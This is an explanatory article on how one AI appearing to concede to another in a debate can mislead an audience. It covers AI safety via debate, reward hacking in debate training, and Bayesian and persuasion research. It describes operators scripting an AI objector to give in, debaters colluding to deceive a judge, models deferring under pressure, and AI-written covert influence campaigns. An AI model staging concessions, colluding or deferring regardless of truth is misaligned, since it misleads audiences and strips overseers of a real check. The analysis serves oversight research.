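# Staged concessions between AI systems: how one AI appearing to persuade another can mislead an audience

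## What a staged concession is and how AI debate works

A concession is a statement by one side in an argument that it now accepts the other side's claim. When two AI systems argue in front of an audience and one concedes, the audience may treat the concession as evidence that the claim is true. A concession is staged if an operator, or the AI systems themselves, arranged it in advance to influence the audience. The topic draws on research into persuasion and AI safety. AI safety researchers have proposed having AI systems argue against each other so that people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

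Suppose a website shows visitors a conversation between two AI systems about heating an old house. One, the advocate, claims that a heat pump would cost less to run than the gas boiler. The other, the objector, replies that old houses leak heat and that the pump would hardly ever switch off. The advocate answers that an installer sizes the pump to the heat loss. The objector then says that a unit of electricity costs much more than a unit of gas. The advocate answers that the pump delivers three units of heat for every unit of electricity. "I came in doubtful," the objector writes, "but you've convinced me."

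Whether that last answer is good enough depends on the ratio of electricity to gas prices, which neither system gives. The pump is cheaper to run if electricity costs two and a half times as much as gas, but not if it costs four times as much. A visitor who knows the local prices can work out which is cheaper and ignore the concession, but a visitor who doesn't know them has little else to go on.

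### Four causes of the same transcript

At least four causes could have produced this same conversation, word for word. One is a good argument. The objector would have held out against a worse reply, so its concession is some evidence of the reply's quality. Another is deference. A language model can drop a position merely because the other speaker keeps pressing, in which case it would have conceded just as readily to a bad reply. Nobody planned such a concession, so it isn't staged, but it can mislead a visitor just as badly.

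The third possibility is that an operator instructed the AI to concede, which takes very little engineering. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, put people into a text chat with two agents that both ran on the language model GPT-4.1. One agent tried to persuade the human participant and the other agent, called "Yuu", to adopt healthier eating habits. Yuu's instructions at first called for questions and counterarguments. In the conditions where Yuu was to give in, the software replaced those instructions at the third turn, however good the persuader's arguments were. The new instructions told the model to agree and to express an intention to act. The advice itself, to eat regular and balanced meals, was sound, so a concession can be staged in support of a true claim as well as a false one.

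The two systems might also coordinate without any person telling them to. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker models supervise stronger ones in several games, including a debate. For the debate game, they assumed that the debaters were really opposing each other. They list this as a limitation because "advanced agents might collaborate to deceive the judge", a possibility they did not test.

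A concession is staged only if an operator instructs it or the systems coordinate it. Some cases are harder to classify. If an operator picks a model known to give in easily to play the objector, the operator has arranged the ending without scripting it, and that seems to count as staging. If an operator runs an honest exchange twenty times and publishes only the one run that ended in a concession, the concession wasn't staged, but the selection misleads the audience.

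### Public conversations and oversight

People encounter arguing AI systems in two settings. In one, a product or a campaign shows the conversation to the public. Google's *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook* describes a feature that turns a user's documents into a spoken discussion between two AI hosts. One format is a formal debate, and the user can add a prompt that sets the topics or the level of expertise. The owner can download the recording and share it with people who don't know what the prompt said. This isn't sinister, and Google describes the discussions as reflections of the documents, not the hosts' opinions. But a listener who hears one host adopt the other's view cannot tell from the audio why it did.

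People who run covert campaigns have a stronger motive. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports on an operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review", which used ChatGPT to write both social media posts and the replies to them. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the network produced dozens of critical comments about a game and then a long article claiming that the game had met widespread backlash. An operator who already writes both the post and the replies needs only one more instruction to make a hostile commenter change sides.

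In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect such operations to grow into fleets of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities, which vary their tone while working toward a shared goal. They warn that people may overestimate how informative it is when many voices that only seem independent agree. Their warning is a conditional projection about agreement in general. A concession is a special case in which the voice that agrees has first established itself as an opponent.

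In oversight, the audience is a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who reads the exchange and decides which answer to accept. The judge usually can't check the answer unaided, so debate relies on two debaters to expose each other's errors. A staged concession removes that check, whereas a reader misled by one on a website could still look up the price of gas with some effort. In oversight, a staged concession can also do harm beyond the single verdict, because developers may use the judge's decisions as rewards in training.

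### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* for tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge directly, even after seeing the finished answer. In the simplest version, two AI debaters receive the same question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, so neither is forced to defend a falsehood. The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each is trained to maximise its own chance of winning, which is the main reason to expect that they won't collude. After training, users can ask for an answer without a debate.

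"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never had to think of passports, because each debater had a reason to bring up whatever hurt the other's case. If the first debater had switched to Hawaii, it would have lost, because switching would have admitted that Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

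AI debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues state as their central claim. If this is true, the best way to win a debate is to tell the truth convincingly. They add that whether it is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

They also make an argument from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that reads a question q and some statements and outputs yes or no. With a single persuader, the judge can be led to the right answer on any question where

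∃x H(q, x)

settles the matter, that is, where the answer is yes exactly when some statement x makes H accept. These are the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Now add an opponent who speaks second and wants the judge to say no. The condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

meaning that some opening statement survives every possible reply. This covers a larger class of problems, and each extra turn enlarges it further. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach that limit.

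The formula also shows how a staged concession would weaken debate. ∀y represents an opponent who searches all possible replies for one that refutes the claim. If the opponent is secretly helping, the condition only has to hold for some reply instead of every reply, so it becomes ∃x ∃y H(q, x, y). The judge still sees two speakers taking turns, but their statements test the claim no harder than one longer statement from a single persuader would.

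In the 2018 paper's one small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

Debate now also works as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model from Google's Gemini family to be both a solver that answers mathematics problems and a critic that argues against the solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. A solver trained against the same judge without a critic soon learned to write wrong solutions the judge would accept, a failure called reward hacking, and its accuracy fell.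 With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy on problems held back from training was about 74.7%, against 72.6% without it. The researchers had to cap the length of the critic's turns because the judge favoured wordy answers. In early runs without a cap, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Researchers test whether the second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI or human expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this baseline. Its judges had to answer hard questions about science fiction stories that they couldn't read, while the experts could read the stories and reveal short quotations. The researchers assigned the consultant the correct answer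 only half the time, to represent a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, in which raters can't always tell true answers from plausible false ones. With skilled human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. With GPT-4 as the expert, the researchers found no difference between the two methods.

In later studies, judges fairly consistently did better with debate than with consultancy, but debate's advantage over judges answering alone was less clear. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as judges and found debate better than consultancy on every task when they assigned the consultant's side at random. Debate was clearly better than having the judge answer alone only where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Carro, Mester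 and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, questioned people about unfamiliar science and technology before and after an exchange. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but barely changed with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one set of runs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

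Consultancy is also close to how most people use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. A debate becomes much like a consultancy once one side concedes, since only one answer still has a defender. But a consultancy judge knows that nobody is checking the consultant, while a judge who has seen a staged concession thinks the other side checked the answer and found nothing wrong.

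Some designers want concessions to happen. The Disagreement Resolution protocol, described in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lets two AI advisers switch to each other's answer before the judge decides. Concessions are a normal part of this procedure, and the judge sees them.

### Reliance and over-trust

A person who follows an AI's advice has not necessarily been misled. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people who make decisions with AI advice. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an experimenter can observe when a person accepts or rejects a recommendation. Accepting incorrect advice (over-reliance) and rejecting correct advice (under-reliance) are both failures. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell good advice from bad and act on the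 difference. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people may rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whether or not they trust it.

Over-trust here means a fault in belief, in which someone raises their confidence in a conclusion by more than the evidence justifies. The strength of the evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a visitor to the heat pump website starts out 50% confident that the pump is cheaper and becomes 90% confident after reading the objector's surrender, when the exchange warranted only 60%. That is over-trust, even if the pump does turn out to be cheaper and even if the visitor never buys one. Conversely, a judge who accepts the word of an adviser that is right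 nineteen times out of twenty will sometimes accept a wrong answer. An experimenter who scores each decision by its outcome will record those cases as over-reliance, even though the judge's confidence was justified.

The central question about staged concessions is therefore whether seeing one AI give in to another raises confidence more than it should. Experiments can measure how much seeing a concession actually changes the confidence of people or AI judges. Answering the question also requires knowing how much their confidence should change, which depends on how often an objector would have given in if the claim had been false.

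## How much a concession should change your mind

People often have good reason to take a concession seriously. A car dealer who praises a car tells a buyer very little, because the dealer would praise it whatever its condition. Advice against buying the car is much more informative, because it loses the dealer a sale. An objector that accepts the advocate's claim also speaks against its own side. Economists and political scientists have worked out how informative such statements are, mostly by studying politicians who take advice from people with their own interests.

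### Advice from a biased adviser

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, asked how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. Suppose a minister leans towards a project and can ask an adviser who knows more about it but can only answer yes or no. If the adviser also leans towards the project, a yes changes little because the minister expected it, but a no can reverse the decision because it means the project is bad enough to overcome the adviser's own leaning. Calvert concluded that under certain reasonable conditions a rational decision maker should prefer sources that share their leaning, even when biased advice is no easier to get than any other. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers that neutral advice would not reveal.

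Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built on Calvert's model and turned it into a game with explicit payoffs. The project is worth p + ε to the minister and a + ε to the adviser, and dropping it is worth zero to both. Everyone knows the leanings p and a. Only the adviser knows ε, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between −t and t. The adviser says yes whenever a + ε is at least zero. The minister's best estimate of ε is then the midpoint of the range that the answer leaves open:

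after a yes: (t − a)/2

after a no: −(t + a)/2

When t = 10, an adviser who likes the project (a = 6) says yes 80% of the time. A yes raises the estimate of ε by only 2, while a no lowers it by 8. If the minister's own leaning is also 6, a no brings the project's expected value to −2, and the minister drops it. A neutral adviser (a = 0) would say no half the time, but that no would lower the estimate by only 5. The project's expected value would still be 1, so the minister would go ahead whatever the neutral adviser said.

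An objector in an AI debate is like an adviser who leans toward no. With a = −6, the adviser says yes only 20% of the time, and a yes raises the estimate by 8.

Letterie and Swank then added a parliament that must approve the project and leans against it. If parliament is hostile enough, the minister does best to choose an adviser whose leaning is closer to parliament's, because a yes from that adviser is more convincing. But such an adviser also rejects some projects the minister wants. An operator who stages a concession avoids this risk because the apparent sceptic is certain to say yes.

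The audience goes wrong in that case because it misunderstands how the objector behaves. In *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, a review of theories of biased news, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) explain that how far a rational reader's belief moves depends on the reporting strategy the reader thinks the source follows, which may not be the one it actually follows. A visitor who takes the objector for a real sceptic will apply the model correctly to its concession and still end up too confident.

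Voters seem to discount predictable advice. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, compared the voting intentions of American newspaper readers before and after their paper endorsed a presidential candidate in 2000 or 2004. They estimated how predictable each endorsement was from the paper's ownership and its readers' politics. In 2000 the *New York Times* had an estimated 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat, and its endorsement of Al Gore moved less than 1% of its readers. The most surprising endorsements among the top twenty papers, in the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times*, moved about 3%. These figures for single papers come from the fitted model, not separate measurements. The effect lost statistical significance when Knight and Chiang estimated each paper's leaning from the politics of its whole local market instead of its own readers.

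Newspaper readers may have known their paper's politics for years, but someone watching two AI systems on a website usually has only the objector's opening remarks as evidence of its earlier view. An AI system can easily write "I came in doubtful" even if that isn't true.

### Two experts with opposed interests

The economic models closest to debate are models of cheap talk, in which experts can say anything without direct penalty and the listener can't check it. A listener who consults a single biased expert never learns everything the expert knows. Debate adds a second expert. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) found that consulting a second expert after the first never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposite. Even with opposite biases, one statement from each expert isn't enough to reveal everything they know, but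 an extended debate with a chance for rebuttal can be.

Hearing from sources with opposing biases doesn't entirely make up for their bias. In the model in *Are Biased Media Bad for Democracy?* (Wolton, 2018), unbiased news outlets always inform voters better than biased ones do, even when the biased outlets lean in opposite directions. Adding an adviser can also make another adviser less truthful. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) describes cases in which a leader stops consulting a like-minded adviser so that a better-informed but more biased one will keep telling the truth.

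Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved a stronger result for decisions involving more than one issue. Battaglini's 1999 draft opens with the 1977 American debate over the Clean Air Act, in which environmental groups talked about health and almost ignored the economy, while their opponents talked almost entirely about jobs. In the simplest version of the model, each of two experts disagrees with the decision maker on one issue and agrees on the other. The decision maker asks both experts about everything but believes each one only on the issue where their interests coincide. Neither expert can then gain by lying, and the decision maker learns the whole truth. The method works however large the biases are. It also works when each expert's bias affects both issues, as long as the two biases don't lie along the same line, because the decision maker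 can redefine the issues so that each expert again shares the decision maker's interests on one of them.

These results depend on what the experts can arrange between themselves. Krishna and Morgan looked for an equilibrium, in which each expert does the best it can given what the other does, so their analysis excludes binding agreements. In his draft, Battaglini addresses collusion directly. Both experts would sometimes be better off if both lied, but an agreement made beforehand to do so would not hold. If one expert kept it, the other would do best by telling the truth, and the first would then do best by telling the truth too. The proof assumes that each expert's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred outcome, and Battaglini notes that it fails for some other preferences.

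A simpler method can fail once the experts talk to each other. A client might ask two builders what a job will cost and believe the lower figure. Both builders know the true cost and want a bigger budget. Neither can gain by inflating the figure alone, but if they inflate it together, both gain and neither has a reason to back out. Battaglini gives an abstract example with the same structure, in which both experts are biased in the same direction.

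Even Battaglini's stronger method protects only against experts who talk to each other and then act separately. An operator who writes the instructions for both AI systems, as Sasaki and Inaba did, doesn't need any agreement between them to hold without those instructions.

The method would also be hard to apply to the usual form of AI debate. When a judge must choose between two answers and each debater cares only about winning, a debater's interests don't coincide with the judge's on any issue. The rebuttal result is a closer match, and debaters have an advantage over the experts in these models because a judge can check at least part of an argument. But a debater that cared only about winning would never concede, so a concession must have some other cause, such as a reward for accuracy, a tendency to agree or an instruction. To decide how much weight to give a concession, a judge has to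 consider how often each of these causes would produce one when the claim is false.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a 50% chance of being true has odds of 1. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after an observation:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

For a concession, the likelihood ratio is

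P(concession if the claim is true) / P(concession if the claim is false).

As a hypothetical example, suppose an honest opponent concedes in 60% of debates where the other side's claim is true and in 5% of debates where it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.05 = 12, so a concession should multiply a judge's odds that the claim is true by 12. A judge who starts at 50% has odds of 1, which become 12, or a probability of about 92%. A judge who starts at 10% has odds of 1/9, which become 12/9, or about 57%. Both judges should treat the concession as strong evidence, but the second should still be far from certain.

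The rule also lets us work out the ratio implied by a change in belief. The visitor to the heat pump website who went from 50% to 90% behaved as if the objector were nine times as likely to concede when the claim was true as when it was false. If the exchange justified only 60% confidence, the correct ratio was 1.5.

An honest objector often concedes because the advocate made a good point, which the judge has also read. If that point has already made the judge more confident, multiplying the odds by the full 12 would count it twice. The right ratio is the probability of the concession if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Both probabilities should take into account everything the judge already knows. The ratio is close to 1 for a visitor who has already worked out the running costs from local prices.

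### When some debates are staged

Now suppose that operators stage 10% of debates to end in a concession whatever the truth, and that the other 90% are honest. The probability of a concession becomes

if the claim is true: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 = 0.64

if the claim is false: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145

The likelihood ratio falls from 12 to 0.64/0.145, or about 4.4, so a judge who starts at 50% should now rise only to about 82%. A judge who doesn't know about the staging will still rise to 92%, and the difference is over-trust. That judge expects to be wrong about 8% of the time after a concession but will be wrong more than 18% of the time.

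The damage is this large because honest opponents rarely concede to false claims. In 1,000 debates about false claims, they concede in 45, and staging adds another 100 concessions. In 1,000 debates about true claims, they concede in 540, so another 100 staged concessions make little difference. Operators staged one debate in ten, but about a quarter of the debates that end in a concession are staged.

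Better debaters can't fully solve this problem. Let c be the share of debates that operators stage in this way. Let h be the probability that an honest opponent concedes to a true claim, and f the probability that it concedes to a false one. The likelihood ratio is

[(1 − c)h + c] / [(1 − c)f + c].

The numerator is a probability, so it is at most 1. The denominator is at least c, because f can't be negative. The ratio therefore can't exceed 1/c, and it reaches that limit only if honest opponents concede to every true claim and to no false one. For a judge who starts at 50%, confidence after a concession should never exceed 1/(1 + c).

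| Share of debates staged | Ratio with the honest opponents above | Confidence, starting from 50% | Highest possible ratio | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 92% | no limit | no limit below 100% |
| 1% | 10.2 | 91% | 100 | 99% |
| 5% | 6.4 | 86% | 20 | 95% |
| 10% | 4.4 | 82% | 10 | 91% |
| 25% | 2.4 | 71% | 4 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% | 2 | 67% |

A judge rarely knows c, but for a single concession can use the average of the values they think possible. For example, a judge who thinks operators are equally likely to stage none of the debates or 20% of them can use 10%. The share should be for debates similar to the one being judged, because staging may be rare in a research laboratory and common on websites that sell heat pumps.

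Knowing c exactly would prevent over-trust but wouldn't restore the information lost to staging. Gentzkow and colleagues use the standard result that adding random noise to a report can't help anyone make better decisions, whatever their goals. Staging that doesn't depend on the truth adds this kind of noise, because it randomly replaces some honest outcomes with concessions.

Staging does not weaken a refusal to concede as evidence, because only honest debates can end in a refusal here. The likelihood ratio for a refusal is still 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, so a judge who starts at 50% should drop to about 30% when the objector refuses.

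The 1/c limit assumes that operators stage concessions equally often for true and false claims. An operator might reasonably stage them only for false ones. If half the claims are true and the staged 10% of debates all support false claims, operators stage 20% of debates about false claims. A false claim then wins a concession 24% of the time and a true one still does 60% of the time. The ratio is 2.5, so after a concession the judge should be only about 71% confident that the claim is true. If operators staged concessions only for true claims, a concession would be slightly better evidence than with no staging, because false claims would win no more of them, but the judge would still be misled about why the objector gave in.

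Selecting which honest debates to publish can do as much harm as staging debates. Suppose an operator runs the same debate twenty times with the honest opponent above and publishes one run that ended in a concession, if there is one. The chance of getting at least one concession is almost 100% if the claim is true and about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) if it is false, assuming the runs are independent. The likelihood ratio of the published concession therefore falls from 12 to about 1.6, even though nobody told the opponent what to write.

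### When the objector gives in to anyone

A concession can also be worthless as evidence when nobody has staged or selected anything. If an objector concedes equally often to true and false claims, then h = f, the ratio is 1, and the judge's confidence should not change. This holds whether the objector concedes 5% or 95% of the time, and however sincere its change of mind seems. An objector that defers to any confident speaker is close to this case.

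Most real objectors probably fall somewhere between complete deference and the honest opponent in the example, so a judge needs to know how often an objector concedes to false claims as well as to true ones. An objector that concedes to 90% of true claims sounds discerning, but if it also concedes to 60% of false ones, the ratio of the two rates is only 1.5. A more stubborn objector that concedes to 35% of true claims and 5% of false ones has a ratio of 7. The gap between the rates is 30 percentage points for both objectors, but a judge who starts out 50% confident in a claim should move to 60% if the first objector concedes and to about 88% if the second does.

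## Answered objections and converts in persuasion research

Since the 1940s, psychologists have run experiments on how messages change people's opinions, nearly always with human speakers. A staged concession between two AI systems combines two kinds of message they studied separately. In the heat pump conversation, the objector raises doubts and the advocate answers them, which makes the exchange a kind of two-sided message. Then the objector changes sides, like the speaker of a conversion message.

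### Objections with and without answers

A one-sided message gives only the arguments for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also mentions arguments against it. In research published in 1949, Hovland and colleagues tested both on American soldiers, using messages about the war against Japan. The one-sided message worked better on soldiers who already agreed with it, and the two-sided message worked better on those who initially disagreed.

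Allen expected the audience's starting position to matter in the same way across other experiments. *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages* (Allen, 1991) combined the results statistically and found instead that persuasiveness depended on whether the speaker answered the opposing arguments. Messages that answered them, called refutational, were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while nonrefutational messages, which mentioned opposing arguments without answering them, were less persuasive. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen et al., 1990) had found the same order in an experiment with 17 different messages.

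A heat pump brochure that says old houses leak heat is refutational if it answers that an installer sizes the pump to the heat loss, and nonrefutational if it goes on to praise the pump's quietness.

Answering objections may help a speaker because listeners think less of someone who seems to be hiding the other side. Merely mentioning an objection can avoid that impression, but it also gives the audience a reason to disagree, which an answer weakens. Answers also seem to make the speaker more credible. *The impact of refutation on credibility* describes an experiment in which 853 teenagers read messages against binge drinking or marijuana. They found the message and its source more credible when the message answered the objections it raised, although the benefit varied with the topic and the tone of the arguments.

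In O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, messages on social and political topics were less persuasive when they left objections unanswered, but consumer advertisements were not. Advertisements that admitted a drawback without answering it were about as persuasive as one-sided ones, and audiences found them more credible. People probably expect an advertisement to hide a product's faults, so an admission may surprise them. The drawbacks that advertisers admit also tend to be minor. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026), which reviews this literature before reporting new experiments, cites evidence that answering an objection matters most when it concerns something the audience thinks is important. Running costs are important to almost anyone choosing a heating system, so a seller of heat pumps probably needs to answer objections about them.

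### The size of the effect

O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, gives the averages from the 1999 meta-analysis as correlations. A correlation (r) of 0 means the two kinds of message persuade equally well, and 1 would mean the choice of message completely determined who was persuaded. Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones (average r = 0.08 over 42 studies), while nonrefutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones (average r = −0.05 over 65 studies).

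These differences are small. If half of all readers in each comparison were persuaded, an r of 0.08 would mean that the refutational version persuaded 54 of every 100 readers and the one-sided version 46. An r of −0.05 would mean that the nonrefutational version persuaded about 48 of every 100 readers and the one-sided version about 53.

An average can also hide large differences between studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed meta-analyses of 30 choices a persuader might face, covering 1,149 studies and about 280,000 participants. For each choice, they calculated the average effect and a 95% prediction interval, the range where the effect in a new study of the same kind would probably fall. This table lists the choices most relevant to a conversation with objections and answers.

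| Choice | Studies | Average r | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence or less | 31 | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |
| Strong arguments or weak ones | 13 | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| Arguments spelled out or left implicit | 18 | 0.138 | −0.113 to 0.372 |
| Conclusion stated or omitted | 17 | 0.102 | −0.185 to 0.373 |
| Two-sided or one-sided | 107 | −0.002 | −0.277 to 0.273 |

The median of the average effects across all 30 choices was about 0.10. Sidedness had the smallest average effect, based on 107 studies and 20,111 people. This is consistent with the earlier findings, because the 107 studies combine the 42 refutational and 65 nonrefutational ones, whose opposite effects cancel out.

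The prediction interval for sidedness is more surprising, running from a clear disadvantage for two-sided messages to a clear advantage. Part of the spread comes from mixing the two types, but their averages are only 0.13 apart and the interval is 0.55 wide, so most of the variation must come from something else, such as the topic, the audience or the quality of the answers. Of the 30 intervals, 28 included both positive and negative values. When O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at narrower conditions, such as a particular kind of audience, the results didn't become much more predictable.

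O'Keefe and Hoeken warn against reading these figures as proof that persuasion hardly works, because two versions of a message can both be highly effective and differ very little in effectiveness. But the figures suggest that an operator can't rely on a sceptical character to make a web page more convincing. The amount of evidence on the page is more reliable, since it is one of only two choices whose interval lay entirely above zero. In the heat pump conversation, the claim that the pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity may therefore do more to persuade visitors than the objection that prompted it.

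### Newer experiments on strong opinions

Recent experiments have focused on people who firmly believe the opposite of what the message says. *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2024) reports three studies with 963 participants, in which two-sided messages made people with strong attitudes more open to contrary positions. According to *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages*, Xu and Petty found this effect on self-reported openness but not on the attitudes themselves.

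*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* measured changes of belief among 1,124 people in Germany, all of whom said at the start that they believed homeopathy works better than a placebo. Participants read about individual studies that favoured homeopathy and about the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. Some read about the studies first and others about the consensus first. In the first two experiments, everyone who read these texts also rated how trustworthy homeopathy research was after each one.

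Participants who read the favourable studies first were more likely to reject homeopathy. In the first experiment, their probability of disbelief was 35 percentage points higher than in a control group, compared with 19 points for those who read the consensus first. The researchers suspected that the ratings were responsible. A believer who had just read something agreeable and rated the research as trustworthy would find it awkward to dismiss the same research when it turned out to point the other way.

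A third experiment, with 516 people, tested this by leaving out the ratings for some participants. With the ratings, putting the favourable studies first raised the probability of disbelief by 18 points compared with the reverse order. Without the ratings, it lowered that probability by 3 points, which was not a significant difference. Another group read only the consensus, and more people in that group gave up their belief than in any other. Three of the four two-sided versions did significantly worse than this one-sided message. The fourth, which put the favourable studies first and included the ratings, did not differ significantly from it.

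The homeopathy messages answered the favourable studies only by pointing to the evidence as a whole, so they may have been closer to nonrefutational than refutational messages. If so, the result agrees with Allen and O'Keefe. A single extra question in the middle of the text changed which order worked better, which also shows why a prediction interval can be so wide.

None of these comparisons measures over-trust. An answered objection is some evidence for a claim, because true claims tend to have better answers than false ones, so readers who become more confident after seeing one may be responding sensibly. But the writer of a two-sided message chooses which objections to include, and can leave out any that have no good answer. In an honest debate, the opponent chooses the objections and looks for the most damaging one. A staged exchange looks like a debate, but its objections are selected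 as they are in a two-sided message, so a reader may credit the advocate for answering objections that nobody tried to make difficult.

### Speakers who say they have changed sides

People have used conversion stories as evidence for centuries. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, mention that people who wanted to join a Puritan church had to describe their transformation to the congregation, to show that God had saved them. They also mention a staged political example, "Confessions of a Republican", a 1964 advertisement for President Lyndon Johnson in which an actor explained why he was abandoning his party.

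Lyons and colleagues tested whether such messages work, using a speech by a real convert, the British environmental writer Mark Lynas. Lynas had helped lead the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops but later came to support them, and he explained his change of mind at the Oxford Farming Conference in 2013. The researchers cut a recording of the speech into three videos and showed one to each of 727 American adults.

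In the first video, which lasted a minute and a half, Lynas simply argued for GM crops, saying that they need less insecticide, that farmers in poor countries benefit from them and are eager to grow them, and that the technology is safer and more precise than conventional breeding. In the second, which was about as long, he listed his former beliefs, called them myths and set his new beliefs against them. The third lasted more than three minutes and added his account of how he changed his mind. He had realised that he was defending the science on climate change while ignoring it on GM crops, and had gone back to read the research.

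Viewers of either conversion video rated Lynas's arguments about 0.28 points stronger on a seven-point scale than viewers of the first video did. Viewers who rated the arguments as stronger also tended to have more favourable attitudes to GM crops. The researchers multiplied these two relationships to estimate how much the conversion videos improved attitudes by making the arguments seem stronger. This indirect effect was 0.15 on the attitude scale for both versions, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Lynas did not seem significantly more credible in the conversion videos, and the estimated effect through credibility was only about 0.01. Explaining how he changed his mind had no measurable effect beyond that of saying he had changed it.

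The total effect was probably smaller than the indirect one. Lyons and colleagues also estimated the videos' direct effect, meaning any influence that didn't pass through argument strength or credibility, and found it slightly negative and not significant. Adding the direct and indirect effects gives a total of about 0.08 for the shorter conversion video and 0.13 for the longer one. They report no test of whether these totals differ from zero. As correlations, the totals would be roughly 0.06 and 0.09, close to O'Keefe's average of 0.08 for refutational messages in general.

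That similarity matters because the conversion videos were also refutational. In them, Lynas raised the usual objections to GM crops and rejected them, which he didn't do in the first video. The experiment had no version in which he answered the same objections without having once believed them, so the conversion itself may have contributed nothing. Also, 54% of the people who saw the first video said that Lynas had changed his mind, compared with just over 90% of those who saw the other two. If many of that 54% really believed this, the experiment would have underestimated the effect of knowing about a conversion.

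The evidence that argument strength explains the effect is also weaker than it looks. Participants reported their attitudes before rating the arguments. The ratings included whether an argument had made them feel confident about GM crops and how much they agreed with it, which is close to asking about their attitudes again. Anyone who had become more favorable to GM crops for some other reason would probably have rated the arguments highly too.

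### Conflicting results on vaccination

Two later experiments on COVID-19 vaccination also found that conversion messages improved attitudes, but the explanations for the effect differed from that of Lyons and colleagues. In *Facing the Strain*, Conlin, Baker and colleagues (2023) compared two-sided conversion messages with one-sided advocacy among people hesitant about the vaccine. The conversion messages improved attitudes and intentions to get vaccinated. The speaker's credibility mediated the effect on attitudes among the most hesitant, while counterarguing, the objections people raise in their own minds as they listen, mediated it among the less hesitant.

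Conlin, Kumble and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Routing Persuasion*, studied American adults who had not had the vaccine. Conversion messages again produced more favourable attitudes than one-sided messages, but did not directly reduce resistance to vaccination. This time, homophily, the feeling that the speaker is similar to oneself, mediated the effect. The researchers had also predicted that argument strength would mediate it, as in the Lynas experiment, but did not find this.

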